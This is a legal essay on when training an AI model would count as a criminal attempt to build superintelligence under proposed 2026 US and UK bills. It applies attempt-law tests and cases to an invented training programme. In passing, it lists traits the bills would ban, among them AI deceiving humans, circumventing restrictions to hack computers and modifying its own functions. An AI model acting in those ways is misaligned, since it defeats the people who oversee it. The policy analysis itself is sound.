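# When Training an AI Model Would Count as Attempting to Build Superintelligence

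## Attempt, preparation and the stages of a large training run

A criminal attempt is the crime of trying to commit another crime. If someone shoots at a neighbour and misses, a court will readily convict him of attempted murder. The case is harder if the police stop him before he fires, before he reaches the neighbour's house, or before he has bought the gun. At an early enough stage he has only prepared, and preparing to commit a crime is usually not a crime. Judges have argued for well over a century about where preparation ends, and they have developed several competing tests.

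In September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills that would make it a crime to build superintelligence, meaning roughly AI that exceeds human performance across most tasks. Neither country has such a law in force. If one did, its courts would have to decide at which stage of building a model the developers had moved from preparing for the crime to attempting it. A large AI model takes months to build, and the police would presumably want to intervene before the last stage. No court appears to have applied the law of attempt to the training of an AI model, so anyone who wants an answer has to reason from decided cases on crimes such as burglary, poisoning and drug dealing.

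### Purpose and act

Attempt has two elements. For American federal law, the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025) gives them as the intent to commit the underlying offence and a substantial step towards it, beyond mere preparation. Not every court uses the phrase "substantial step", so it is safer to say more generally that the accused must have had the completed offence (the crime attempted) as his purpose and must have gone far enough towards committing it.

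The case of a locksmith called Ray illustrates this. It comes from a 1995 study by Paul Robinson and John Darley, as reported in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 3 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017), a draft reform of the criminal law of Washington, D.C. Ray once worked on a safe in the back room of a coin shop, and he remembers that it always held valuable coins. He decides to rob it, visits the shop to make sure the safe is still there, and tells a friend his plan. Later he makes a special tool for cracking the safe, drives to the shop, parks in the lot next door and gets out of his car. His friend has told the police, who arrest him there.

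Ray would not have attempted theft if either the purpose or the act were missing. If the owner of the shop had hired him to repair the safe, he might have made the same tool and parked in the same place, but he would have had no purpose to steal. If he had decided to steal the coins but then sat at home for a year, he would have had the purpose but would not have acted on it.

Purpose is a demanding requirement because the crime must be the person's aim, and knowing that it may happen is not enough. The Commission's draft is a little looser, since it would also cover someone who believed the harmful result was practically certain. Neither version covers someone who simply takes a bad risk.

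The US Congress has never passed a general attempt statute and instead outlaws attempts one offence at a time. Under the case law collected in the Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Attempt*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, a court can convict someone of attempting a federal offence only if the statute defining that offence also forbids attempts. So if Congress banned superintelligence without mentioning attempts, attempting to build it would not be a federal crime. Prosecutors might still charge conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime, since a company's staff routinely agree on what they will do. If Congress did include attempts, an attempt would probably carry the same penalty as the completed offence, as federal attempts almost always do.

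### Why preparation goes unpunished

English law once treated the intention to commit a crime as the crime itself, at least for robbery. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, recorded that an attempt to rob had been a felony in early law, and that the rule had lapsed around the time of Edward III. Attempt became a general crime, covering every kind of offence, only in the nineteenth century. By then a bad intention was no longer enough to convict. Federal judges still worry about convicting people for their thoughts and desires, and for that reason the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has insisted on objective acts that mark the conduct as criminal.

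Preparation involves acts, such as Ray's visit to the coin shop. But without his words to the friend, nothing about the visit is criminal, and convicting him for it would come close to convicting him for the decision.

The visit is also ambiguous, because plenty of people go into coin shops and look around. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute approved in 1962, is a model statute that most states use as a guide. Its drafters feared that "an unfriendly eye" might misread ambiguous behaviour as preparation for a crime. The earlier the step that prosecutors treat as criminal, the more innocent people they will find taking it.

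The Commission also records the argument that drawing the line late gives people a reasonable period in which to abandon the plan, and that the law owes this to citizens whom it treats as capable of governing themselves. The argument is stronger because, in the federal courts, abandonment is no defence once the accused has taken the substantial step. The Model Penal Code allows a defence of renunciation, though not to a person who is only postponing the crime or who gives up because success has begun to look less likely. Where a court allows no such defence, the position of the line also determines how long people can back out without being guilty of an attempt. This matters in practice to a laboratory, because a training programme may include several scheduled meetings at which managers decide whether to continue.

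A late line between preparation and attempt creates a problem for a police officer watching the coin shop. If she waits, Ray may get the coins, but if she moves in early, she may have nothing to charge him with. The Model Penal Code's drafters wanted an earlier line partly because they thought a late one left the police with insoluble dilemmas of this kind.

In practice, courts draw the line between preparation and attempt differently from case to case. According to *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, a section of an American treatise, they will count earlier acts as attempts when the police could not realistically have waited, when the threatened harm is more serious, and when the evidence of intent is stronger. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the Massachusetts judge who later sat on the US Supreme Court, similarly said in 1881 that the line depended on how near the danger was, how great the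 harm would be and how much apprehension people felt.

People who want to ban superintelligence tend to believe that the harm could be catastrophic and hard to reverse. If they are right, the case for intervening early is about as strong as it can be. But early work on a superintelligent system may look exactly like early work on a better coding assistant, so there is an equally strong worry that an unfriendly observer will mistake innocent work for an attempt to build superintelligence.

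A legislature can avoid this problem by making a preparatory act a crime in itself. The textbook example is possession of burglary tools, and Congress has done the same with making plates for counterfeit money. In some cases Congress also punishes attempts to commit the preparatory crime, so liability begins even earlier.

### Measuring from the end or from the beginning

The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission groups the tests for attempt by whether a court measures from the start of the plan or from the completed crime. Under most common-law tests, which judges developed case by case, a court considers how much the accused still had to do, and it tends to draw the line between preparation and attempt late. Under the Model Penal Code, a court considers how much the accused had already done, and it usually draws the line earlier.

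What remains to be done is the concern of five tests:

- Under the last-act test, the accused must have done everything that he himself needed to do. No English-speaking jurisdiction insists on this any more, according to the Model Penal Code's commentary.
- Under the physical proximity test, the court asks whether he had finished preparing and had begun to move directly towards the crime.
- Under the dangerous proximity test, which comes from Holmes, it asks whether he had come dangerously close to success, and it accepts a greater distance when the crime is graver or more likely to come off.
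- Under the probable desistance test, it asks whether he had gone so far that he was unlikely to stop of his own accord.
- English courts apply a statute of 1981 that requires an act "more than merely preparatory". In the case summarised in LCCSA's *Christopher John Moore v Director of Public Prosecutions (2010)* (2010), the judges said that the act must be close enough to the final one that common sense would regard it as part of carrying out the plan.

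Two more tests concern what the accused has already done. The Model Penal Code's substantial-step test, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, requires a substantial step in a course of conduct that the accused planned to end in the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate his purpose. Under the older, common-law unequivocality test, the court asks whether the conduct by itself shows the criminal purpose, as though the jurors were watching a film of it with the sound off. How close the accused came to completing the crime matters little under this test.

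Ray's case shows how much the results of these tests can differ. The Commission thinks his first visit, to check on the safe, would probably be enough for a conviction under the substantial-step test, because the Code's drafters listed reconnoitring the scene among their examples. It would probably not be enough under the common-law tests. By the time Ray is standing in the parking lot with his tool, the Commission expects the tests of nearness, desistance and unequivocality to be satisfied. The last-act test would not be, since he has yet to touch the safe. The Commission may be too confident about unequivocality. Ray is a locksmith, and to an observer who could see him but not hear him, he would look as if he had come to the shop to do his ordinary work, even with a tool for opening safes.

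The two ways of measuring correspond to two views of what attempt law is for. On one view, the court is looking for a dangerous act, one close enough to a finished crime to deserve similar treatment. On the other, it is looking for a dangerous person, who has shown a settled disposition to commit the crime and whom the police happened to catch early. The passage of the Code's commentary that opens *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, another section of a treatise, describes the case law as ambivalent between the two, but the drafters put the actor's disposition first.

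In 2017 the Commission counted twenty-four states that had written the substantial-step test into their codes, and the federal appeals courts had adopted it by decision. California, New York and Massachusetts were among the states that kept common-law approaches. The count overstates the agreement, because some courts that recite the newer test apply it much like an older one. The Ninth Circuit uses the Model Penal Code's phrase "substantial step" but combines it with two common-law tests, requiring the step to demonstrate unequivocally that the crime will take place unless something independent interrupts it. Prosecutors of a California laboratory would have to meet a demanding test in the state courts and quite possibly in the federal courts too.

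### The example programme

Applying any of these tests to AI requires a definite sequence of acts. This example uses an invented laboratory, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Its managers want to build the most capable system they can.

Developers build a large language model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting base model has learned a lot but is awkward to use. In post-training, developers make it more useful and capable, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes post-training as the phase in which models learn to solve science problems,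 write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. These numbers are written as powers of ten. 10^27 is a 1 followed by 27 zeros, and adding one to the exponent means ten times as much arithmetic.

In stage 1, the laboratory obtains 200,000 AI chips, secures buildings and electricity for them, and collects training text. Neither the chips nor the text commits the laboratory to training a particular model.

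Stage 2 consists of twenty scaling experiments, small training runs that help the staff predict how a much larger one will turn out. The smallest takes 10^22 operations, the largest takes 2×10^24, and all twenty together take 10^25. Real laboratories run such experiments for a commercial reason. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, considers them essential because a company wants to know that it has the algorithms right before it commits to a long and costly pretraining run.

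In stage 3 the laboratory launches the main run, which pretrains the big model and takes 10^27 operations. Stage 4 takes place during the main run. After each tenth of the run, the software saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model at that point. The staff evaluate it, and the managers then decide whether to continue. The tenth and last checkpoint is the finished base model.

Stage 5 is post-training, which uses another 2×10^26 operations. At stage 6 the system is finished, and the company uses it on its own premises without selling or announcing it. If the managers aimed at superintelligence and the finished system falls short, they are in much the same position as the man who shot at his neighbour and missed, because they have done everything they planned to do without getting the result they intended.

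Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the calculation counts only the operations that go into the training. If each chip performs 10^15 of these a second, 200,000 chips perform 2×10^20 a second. A run of 10^27 operations then takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The same calculation gives the other entries in the last column.

| Stage | What the laboratory does | Operations | Time on all 200,000 chips |
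|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secures chips and data | none | none |
| 2 | Runs twenty scaling experiments | 10^25 in all | about 14 hours |
| 3 | Launches the main run | 10^27 over the whole run | about 58 days |
| 4 | Evaluates a checkpoint at each tenth of the run | 10^26 between checkpoints, as part of the main run | 5.8 days between checkpoints |
| 5 | Post-trains the base model | 2×10^26 | about 12 days |
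| 6 | Uses the finished system inside the company | no further training | none |

The twenty experiments together use 1% as much compute as the main run, and the largest is one five-hundredth of the main run's size. By its first checkpoint, the main run has used ten times as much compute as all the experiments combined. The table's figure of fourteen hours is a little artificial because it assumes that the experiments use the whole cluster, which no laboratory would allow. The experiments would take 58 days if run one after another on 2,000 chips, a hundredth of the total. The main run takes the same time on all the chips.

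How far the laboratory has got through the programme depends on what one counts. Training takes 1.21×10^27 operations altogether, and the laboratory has used less than 1% of that when the experiments end. By then, however, it may be halfway through in calendar time, and it has bought the chips and probably settled most of the hard technical questions. A judge who looked at what the laboratory had already done would therefore find it much further along than one who looked only at the computation remaining.

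### The example beside real training runs

A main run of 10^27 operations is large by the standards of 2026, but not far-fetched. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations, half as many as in this example. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles about every five months.

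The record for the largest known training run has not kept up with the trend. Grok 4 already held the record in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) invited forecasts on whether anyone would reach 10^27 before June 2027. Either the largest runs are growing more slowly or companies have stopped disclosing them.

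AI companies keep their models' training compute to themselves. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) calls on them to publish the figure for each model, which they could do immediately. When a developer releases too little information, Epoch AI has sometimes had to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores.

But in early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed a figure that suggested smaller runs than outsiders had assumed. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The example's main run is more than ten times that size. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes post-training and considered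 it bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters.

The exceptions to "most" are probably the largest models. *My picture of the present in AI* put Anthropic's Mythos at about 10^27 operations, and *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* gave 1.3×10^27 for what was probably Mythos 5. Vladimir Nesov, a forum commentator who has published several such estimates, lowered them after McCandlish's statement. In a reply to backslashN, he uses roughly 3×10^26 for Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and guesses about 1.5×10^27 for a bigger model whose pretraining the company has postponed until January 2027. These are an outsider's guesses, and he changed them a lot in response to one social-media post. If they are about right, the example is larger than nearly every model released in 2026 and somewhat smaller than a run Anthropic may start within weeks.

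The example's hardware is also realistic. *My picture of the present in AI* calculates that 200,000 Nvidia H100s, running at 40% of their peak speed, perform 1.3×10^27 operations in three months. At that pace, the example's main run would take about 72 days instead of 58. Those chips would draw about 300 megawatts, and a leading AI company already had one or two gigawatts available in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, so the invented laboratory could run its whole programme on less than a third of it.

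Nobody can tell from these figures how capable the finished system would be. Nesov estimates that methods that became available during 2026 make pretraining about three times as efficient per operation, so a laboratory using them could match an older model with a third of the arithmetic. The number 10^27 determines how long the example programme takes and roughly what it costs. Even the managers may not know, when they launch the main run, whether stage 6 will produce a superintelligent system.

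## What the completed crime would be under the bills of 2026

Whether the same conduct is an attempt or a completed crime depends on how the law defines the crime. Suppose that Ray, the locksmith who plans to rob a coin shop, forces the back door one night and the police arrest him as he steps inside. He has only attempted theft, since the coins are still in the safe. But he has already committed burglary, which in most places means entering a building unlawfully in order to steal. And if the state forbids possessing burglary tools, he committed that crime when he finished making his tool.

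The definition also determines where an attempt begins. Trying the handle of the back door might be mere preparation for theft under a strict test, but it is fairly clearly an attempt at burglary. So nobody can say when a laboratory attempts to build superintelligence until a legislature has fixed the completed offence. It could write that offence in three main forms:

- A developer commits a result offence only once a superintelligent system exists. Murder has this form, because there is no murder without a death.
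- A developer commits an activity offence by engaging in activities designed to develop such a system, whether or not one results. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 has an example. Anyone who intends to commit an act of terrorism and does anything at all to prepare for it faces up to life in prison.
- A developer commits a threshold offence by training a model with more than a fixed number of operations. It works like a speed limit, which a driver can break without endangering anyone.

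### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). Their definition of superintelligence became narrower between the two dates. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, and AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the introduced text covers any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

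The difference between matching and exceeding would have mattered immediately. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that equals human reasoning. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have argued that OpenAI had just released a superintelligent system. The later wording makes that argument harder, but a court would still have to decide whose performance a system must exceed. Today's models already outperform the average adult at many written tasks, but outperforming the best expert in most fields is much harder.

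The bill's central ban is on developing or deploying such a system, but "develop" can mean either working on a system or completing one. A company that gave up on a drug after ten years of work was developing a drug all that time, but it never developed one. If the ban covers only finished development, it creates a result offence, and a laboratory whose system falls short has committed an attempt at most. If it covers the work itself, it creates an activity offence, and the laboratory might be guilty of the completed crime on the first day. American courts would probably prefer the result reading, because they resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused and avoid readings that make some of its words redundant. If the Act also punished attempts, as its sponsors promised, the activity reading would make that part nearly redundant.

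The bill would also ban some systems that are not superintelligent. According to Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026), it covers traits that might bring superintelligence about, which it calls precursor characteristics, and it names six of them. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, and using it only inside the company would count as deploying it.

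These four verbs would apply to different people at different times. The example laboratory might possess a forbidden system as soon as a checkpoint of the main run could automate AI research, even if nobody made a decision that day. Its lawyers would reply that a checkpoint does not display that capability until somebody tests it. The laboratory would deploy the system at stage 6, even though it never sells it. An investor might pay for the chips at stage 1, but a prosecutor would have trouble calling the funding offence complete before any system had the trait.

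The bill's temporary pause is close to a threshold offence. It would apply to advanced AI systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. As Stan describes it, the pause would start immediately and last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Grok 4, at an estimated 5×10^26 operations, is at 50 times the threshold. But many of the Claude models released in 2026 took far less computation than Grok 4, so some very capable models may be close to the threshold or below it.

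Violations could carry up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). In an early summary, the sponsors proposed the "corporate death penalty" for companies, meaning forced dissolution. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, as Reason notes. An attempt would still require purpose, so a laboratory that was only reckless would not have attempted the crime if its system fell short of superintelligence.

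Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress and might win some Republican support.

### Whether the American bill would punish attempts

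Congress outlaws attempts statute by statute, so an attempt to violate the Act would be a crime only if the Act made it one. Congress could add "or attempts to" to each prohibition, or it could write a single section covering every offence in the Act, as it has done for federal drug crimes. In their early summary, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, promised penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent the pauses and prohibitions", which suggests a single section. The summary has no legal force, so the Act itself would need equivalent wording.

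If it did, there would be several attempt offences: attempting to build superintelligence, attempting to build a system with a precursor trait, and attempting to train a system past 10^25 operations. The word "circumvent" might extend liability further. If a laboratory trained three models on 9×10^24 operations each and then merged them, it could argue that no single training run had reached the limit, but a prosecutor could answer that it had tried to circumvent the pause.

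If the Act left attempts out, prosecutors would have to rely on conspiracy. The general federal conspiracy statute has a maximum sentence of five years in prison, a quarter of what the sponsors propose. It also would not cover a developer who worked alone, although one person is very unlikely to run 200,000 chips without help.

### Whether existing models already qualify

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. In their press release, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of forbidden traits. The article in Reason therefore concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the systems that frontier laboratories are developing now.

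Schlangen concedes that people could argue about what it means to "greatly" accelerate research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research, and people could disagree about whether a doubling is enough. But a system that automates research qualifies even if it doesn't greatly accelerate it. The criticism seems largely right about the text. A court might still read "automate" to mean doing research with very little human help, and the looser language of a press release would not bind it.

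If Schlangen is right, the law of attempt would hardly matter to the leading companies, because they would be guilty of possession on the day the Act took effect unless they had deleted their models. The constitutional ban on retroactive punishment would probably not protect them, because their crime would be keeping the models after that date.

The sponsors might not see this as a flaw. In a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar said that AI had gone in four years from the first version of ChatGPT to models too powerful for anyone to control properly, and that it was less regulated than the average food truck. Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced when their own leaders acknowledge they are losing control. On that view, a law that spared every current model would come too late. Some people in the industry agree, including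 Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supported the bill because he thought superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games".

Casar also told reporters, according to Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with the list of precursor traits. Chartered companies could build advanced AI once the pause ended, but a charter would be of little use if nearly every advanced system displayed a forbidden trait. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but thought a more measured approach was necessary.

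### The British bill

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the original draft of the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill as a private member's bill, meaning one that comes from an individual member and not from the government. It has not become law, and such bills very rarely do, because Parliament has so little time for them (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). The clauses discussed here come from ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the text before Parliament may differ in places.

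Clause 3 of the draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its capabilities to neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition contains no comparison with human intelligence. A system that outdid every living mathematician but could not threaten these institutions would not meet it, while a narrower system that was exceptionally good at hacking might.

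The main offence, in clause 7, is an activity offence. A person commits it by intentionally engaging in "activities designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" such a system, even if no system is ever built. There is also a reckless version. Recklessness usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk, but clause 8 also covers someone who unreasonably failed to give due consideration to a substantial risk, and the court must presume such a risk if certain capabilities have materially improved.

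Clause 7 treats any activity designed to materially improve a "precursor skill" as facilitating superintelligence. Under clause 5, the Home Secretary must designate four of these skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring financial resources, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. They count only if the AI can exercise them without meaningful human direction. A security company with no interest in superintelligence could therefore commit the offence if it trained a model to break into its clients' networks unaided to find the holes before criminals did. Clause 7 rules out good intentions as a defence.

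Clause 14 creates a separate offence of intentionally engaging in a "precursor accelerant". Clause 6 requires the Home Secretary to specify automated AI research and development as one, and defines it as the objective of enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with material autonomy. An AI system has that autonomy when it sets or materially influences the goals or methods of the research and no human has approved them in advance at each material stage. Because the accelerant is an objective, a laboratory engages in it by pursuing that objective, and could commit the offence even if the research made no progress.

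Under clauses 17 and 18, an individual who commits either offence faces up to life in prison. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Both offences continue from day to day, so if the example's main run were criminal, the laboratory would commit a new offence on each of the run's 58 days.

ControlAI's draft has no provision on attempts and does not need one, because in England and Wales the 1981 statute automatically covers attempts at nearly every indictable offence (one that a jury can try). An attempt generally carries the same maximum sentence as the full crime. Clause 26 of the draft would also let the government intervene early without using the criminal law. The Home Secretary could order a laboratory to stop an activity if they reasonably believed that it was likely to break the law and that continuing it would create a material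 risk of contributing to superintelligence. This power would avoid much of the dilemma that the police face outside Ray's coin shop.

### Limits on computation alone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposes a purer threshold rule. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require governments to prohibit training runs above a set size. The initial limit is 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Smaller runs would be lawful, but anyone planning one above 10^22 operations would have to report details including the code, the data and the estimated number of operations, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The agreement would bind only states, so each would need its own criminal statute to punish developers.

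Under a rule like this, a prosecutor needs only a count of operations, which the developer could have made before starting. The model's capabilities and the developer's aims don't matter. But the count is a poor guide to danger, because a fixed limit allows more capable systems every year as training methods improve. MIRI's proposal would let a technical body update the thresholds. The body's director-general could also make emergency changes, which would need an executive council's approval to last more than thirty days. If a criminal statute followed these changes automatically, a training run might be lawful when the laboratory launched it and over the limit a week later.

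*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* relies less on computation alone. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under Article I of the treaty, states must not develop superintelligence or "seek to develop" it, so trying is already a breach. Under another provision, AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An American criminal court could not apply that assumption to a defendant, because the Constitution requires the prosecution to prove intent. But Congress could achieve much the same effect by making it a crime to exceed the limit.

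### The example programme under each offence

Suppose first that the law forbids only the creation of a superintelligent system. No such system exists when the managers launch the main run, so the launch is at most an attempt. They might complete the crime at a late checkpoint or only after post-training. If the finished system is not superintelligent, they never complete it. Under the sponsors' early wording about systems that someone could "easily" modify, the crime might be complete at the end of the main run, when the base model needs only another twelve days of training. Twelve days on 200,000 chips may not count as easy, but this laboratory has already planned and paid for them.

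Under an activity offence, launching the main run would complete the crime if the managers designed the run to produce superintelligence. The scaling experiments would probably complete it earlier, since the laboratory runs them to make the main run succeed. Buying the chips might too, if "facilitate" has its ordinary meaning.

Under the American pause, the managers would complete the offence when the main run reaches 10^25 operations, which takes just under 14 hours on all 200,000 chips. The run is then 1% complete, and the first checkpoint is still five days away. If the police stopped it after ten hours, the managers would not have completed the offence but would very probably have attempted it. None of the scaling experiments reaches the limit, because the largest takes only a fifth of 10^25 operations. All twenty together take exactly 10^25, but they produce twenty separate systems,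 and the sponsors' definition counts the operations used to produce each system.

Under MIRI's limit of 10^24, the main run would become illegal after about 83 minutes. The largest experiment, at 2×10^24, would be illegal on its own, so the laboratory would already have committed the completed crime during stage 2.

| Form of the offence | Closest real text | When the laboratory completes it | Acts that might be an attempt |
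|---|---|---|---|
| Result | US ban on developing superintelligence, on its likelier reading | When a superintelligent system exists, if it ever does | Any earlier stage, or a finished programme that falls short |
| Activity | Clause 7 of the British draft | By the launch of the main run, and probably during the experiments | Very few |
| Threshold of 10^25 | US pause | About 14 hours into the main run | Stages 1 and 2, and the first 14 hours of the main run |
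| Threshold of 10^24 | MIRI's proposed agreement | During the largest scaling experiment | Stage 1 and the earlier part of stage 2 |

A threshold also makes purpose much easier to prove. For an attempt at the result offence, a prosecutor must show that the managers were aiming at superintelligence, which they may sincerely deny. For an attempt at the threshold offence, the prosecutor need only show that they were aiming at a run of more than 10^25 operations, and the laboratory's own schedule includes one of 10^27. The only real dispute would be whether buying chips or running experiments went far enough to count as an attempt.

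### Attempting to prepare

An old objection to punishing attempts at the threshold offence is that they are only preparation to prepare. A training run of 10^25 operations does not hurt anyone by itself. Legislators would forbid it because it might lead to something terrible, so the offence itself already punishes a form of preparation. The Supreme Court of Georgia rejected a similar idea in 1874, when it held that attempted assault was not a crime because an assault was already an attempted battery, and an attempt to attempt was absurd. The usual reasons for not punishing preparation also become stronger the further back the law goes. Buying chips is more ambiguous than launching a run, and it leaves the managers more time to change their minds.

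If the American bill covered attempts, it could criminalize conduct far removed from building superintelligence. Suppose a bank blocks an investor's payment to a laboratory that is building a system to automate AI research. The investor might be guilty of attempting to fund the development of a system with a trait that could lead to superintelligence.

Courts often convict people of attempting crimes that are themselves preparation for other crimes. Burglary is often preparation for theft, and attempted burglary is an ordinary charge. Possessing drugs in order to sell them is preparation for selling them, and federal prosecutors regularly charge people with attempting it. Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and there too Congress has criminalized more than producing a finished weapon. One federal statute provides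 up to 20 years for anyone who willfully participates in the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power, or attempts to. Someone who tries to do what a legislature has made criminal is trying to commit a crime, whatever the legislature's reasons were. The prosecution must still prove both elements of attempt.

The comparison with burglary is a little generous, because a burglar has at least invaded someone else's property, while a laboratory 14 hours into a training run has harmed nobody. Drug possession is a closer comparison. Still, the reply is fairly persuasive for a threshold offence, which centres on a definite act. A court can ask how far the laboratory was from running 10^25 operations on one system, much as it can ask how far Ray was from the shop door.

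The reply is weaker for clause 7 of the British draft, which has no such act. The offence already includes anything designed to facilitate the development of superintelligence, and even work on skills that only indicate that superintelligence is getting closer. To find an attempt, an English court would need an act that was more than merely preparatory to facilitating development but did not itself facilitate it. A laboratory that tried to order chips and was refused might be an example, although a prosecutor could argue that placing the order was already an activity designed to facilitate development. In most cases prosecutors would probably charge the full offence rather than an attempt.

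## The last-act test

In the 1850s John Eagleton contracted to supply bread to the poor of an English parish. Each loaf had to weigh three and a half pounds, according to *Regina v John Eagleton (No 1)*. He supplied lighter loaves, and a parish officer credited his account as if they were full weight. The parish discovered this before making the first payment, according to Casebriefs, a website for law students. The judges had to decide whether Eagleton, who had received only a credit, had attempted to obtain money by false pretences.

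They decided that he had. In *Regina v Eagleton* (1855), the judge Baron Parke held that acts leading only remotely to a crime are not attempts, while acts "immediately connected" with it are. Obtaining the credit was close enough because it was "the last act, depending on himself, towards the payment of the money". Parke added that it would not have been close enough if Eagleton had needed to take any further step to get paid. Lawyers took the last-act test from these words. Because the test covers only acts "depending on himself", a person can meet it while other people still have things to do, as the parish still had to pay Eagleton.

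Sixty years later, Parke's distinction kept a jeweller out of prison. Harry Robinson of Oldham had lost money through the war and decided to recover it from his insurers at Lloyd's. A police sergeant heard cries from his shop, broke in and found him partly tied up. Robinson claimed that robbers had taken £1,500 worth of jewellery, but the police doubted him, searched, and found it hidden. The trial judge sentenced him to six months for attempting to obtain money by false pretences.

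On appeal, according to the Times Law Reports' *Rex v. Robinson* (1915), his barrister pointed out that Robinson had never made a claim. To make one, he would have had to get a form from Lloyd's and fill it in, and Lloyd's would have paid only if his answers satisfied it. The prosecutor admitted that he was asking the court to go further than any previous case. The court quashed the conviction because Robinson had only been preparing evidence for a claim. But the court was not quite as strict as Parke. The Lord Chief Justice said any step to communicate with the underwriters in order to claim would have been enough, so Robinson might have been guilty as soon as he wrote to ask for the form.

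John Stonehouse, a British MP, was convicted of attempt for a similar scheme. In November 1974 he faked his own drowning in Miami so that his wife, who knew nothing of the plan, would collect on his life insurance. She still had to make the claim, but he had nothing left to do except avoid being recognised. Bartle's *The Law on Attempts to Commit Offences in New South Wales* quotes Lord Diplock's remark that Stonehouse had "crossed his Rubicon and burnt his boats". Robinson had also staged an event to deceive an insurer, but he would still have had to make the claim himself.

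### The case for waiting

Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2009) give the test its best modern defence in *When Are Inchoate Crimes Culpable and Why?*, a chapter of *Crime and Culpability*. They argue that a person has done nothing culpable as long as he thinks he can still prevent the harm simply by deciding to. A gunman with his finger on the trigger can still prevent the killing by deciding not to fire, but once he has fired, he can no longer prevent it that way.

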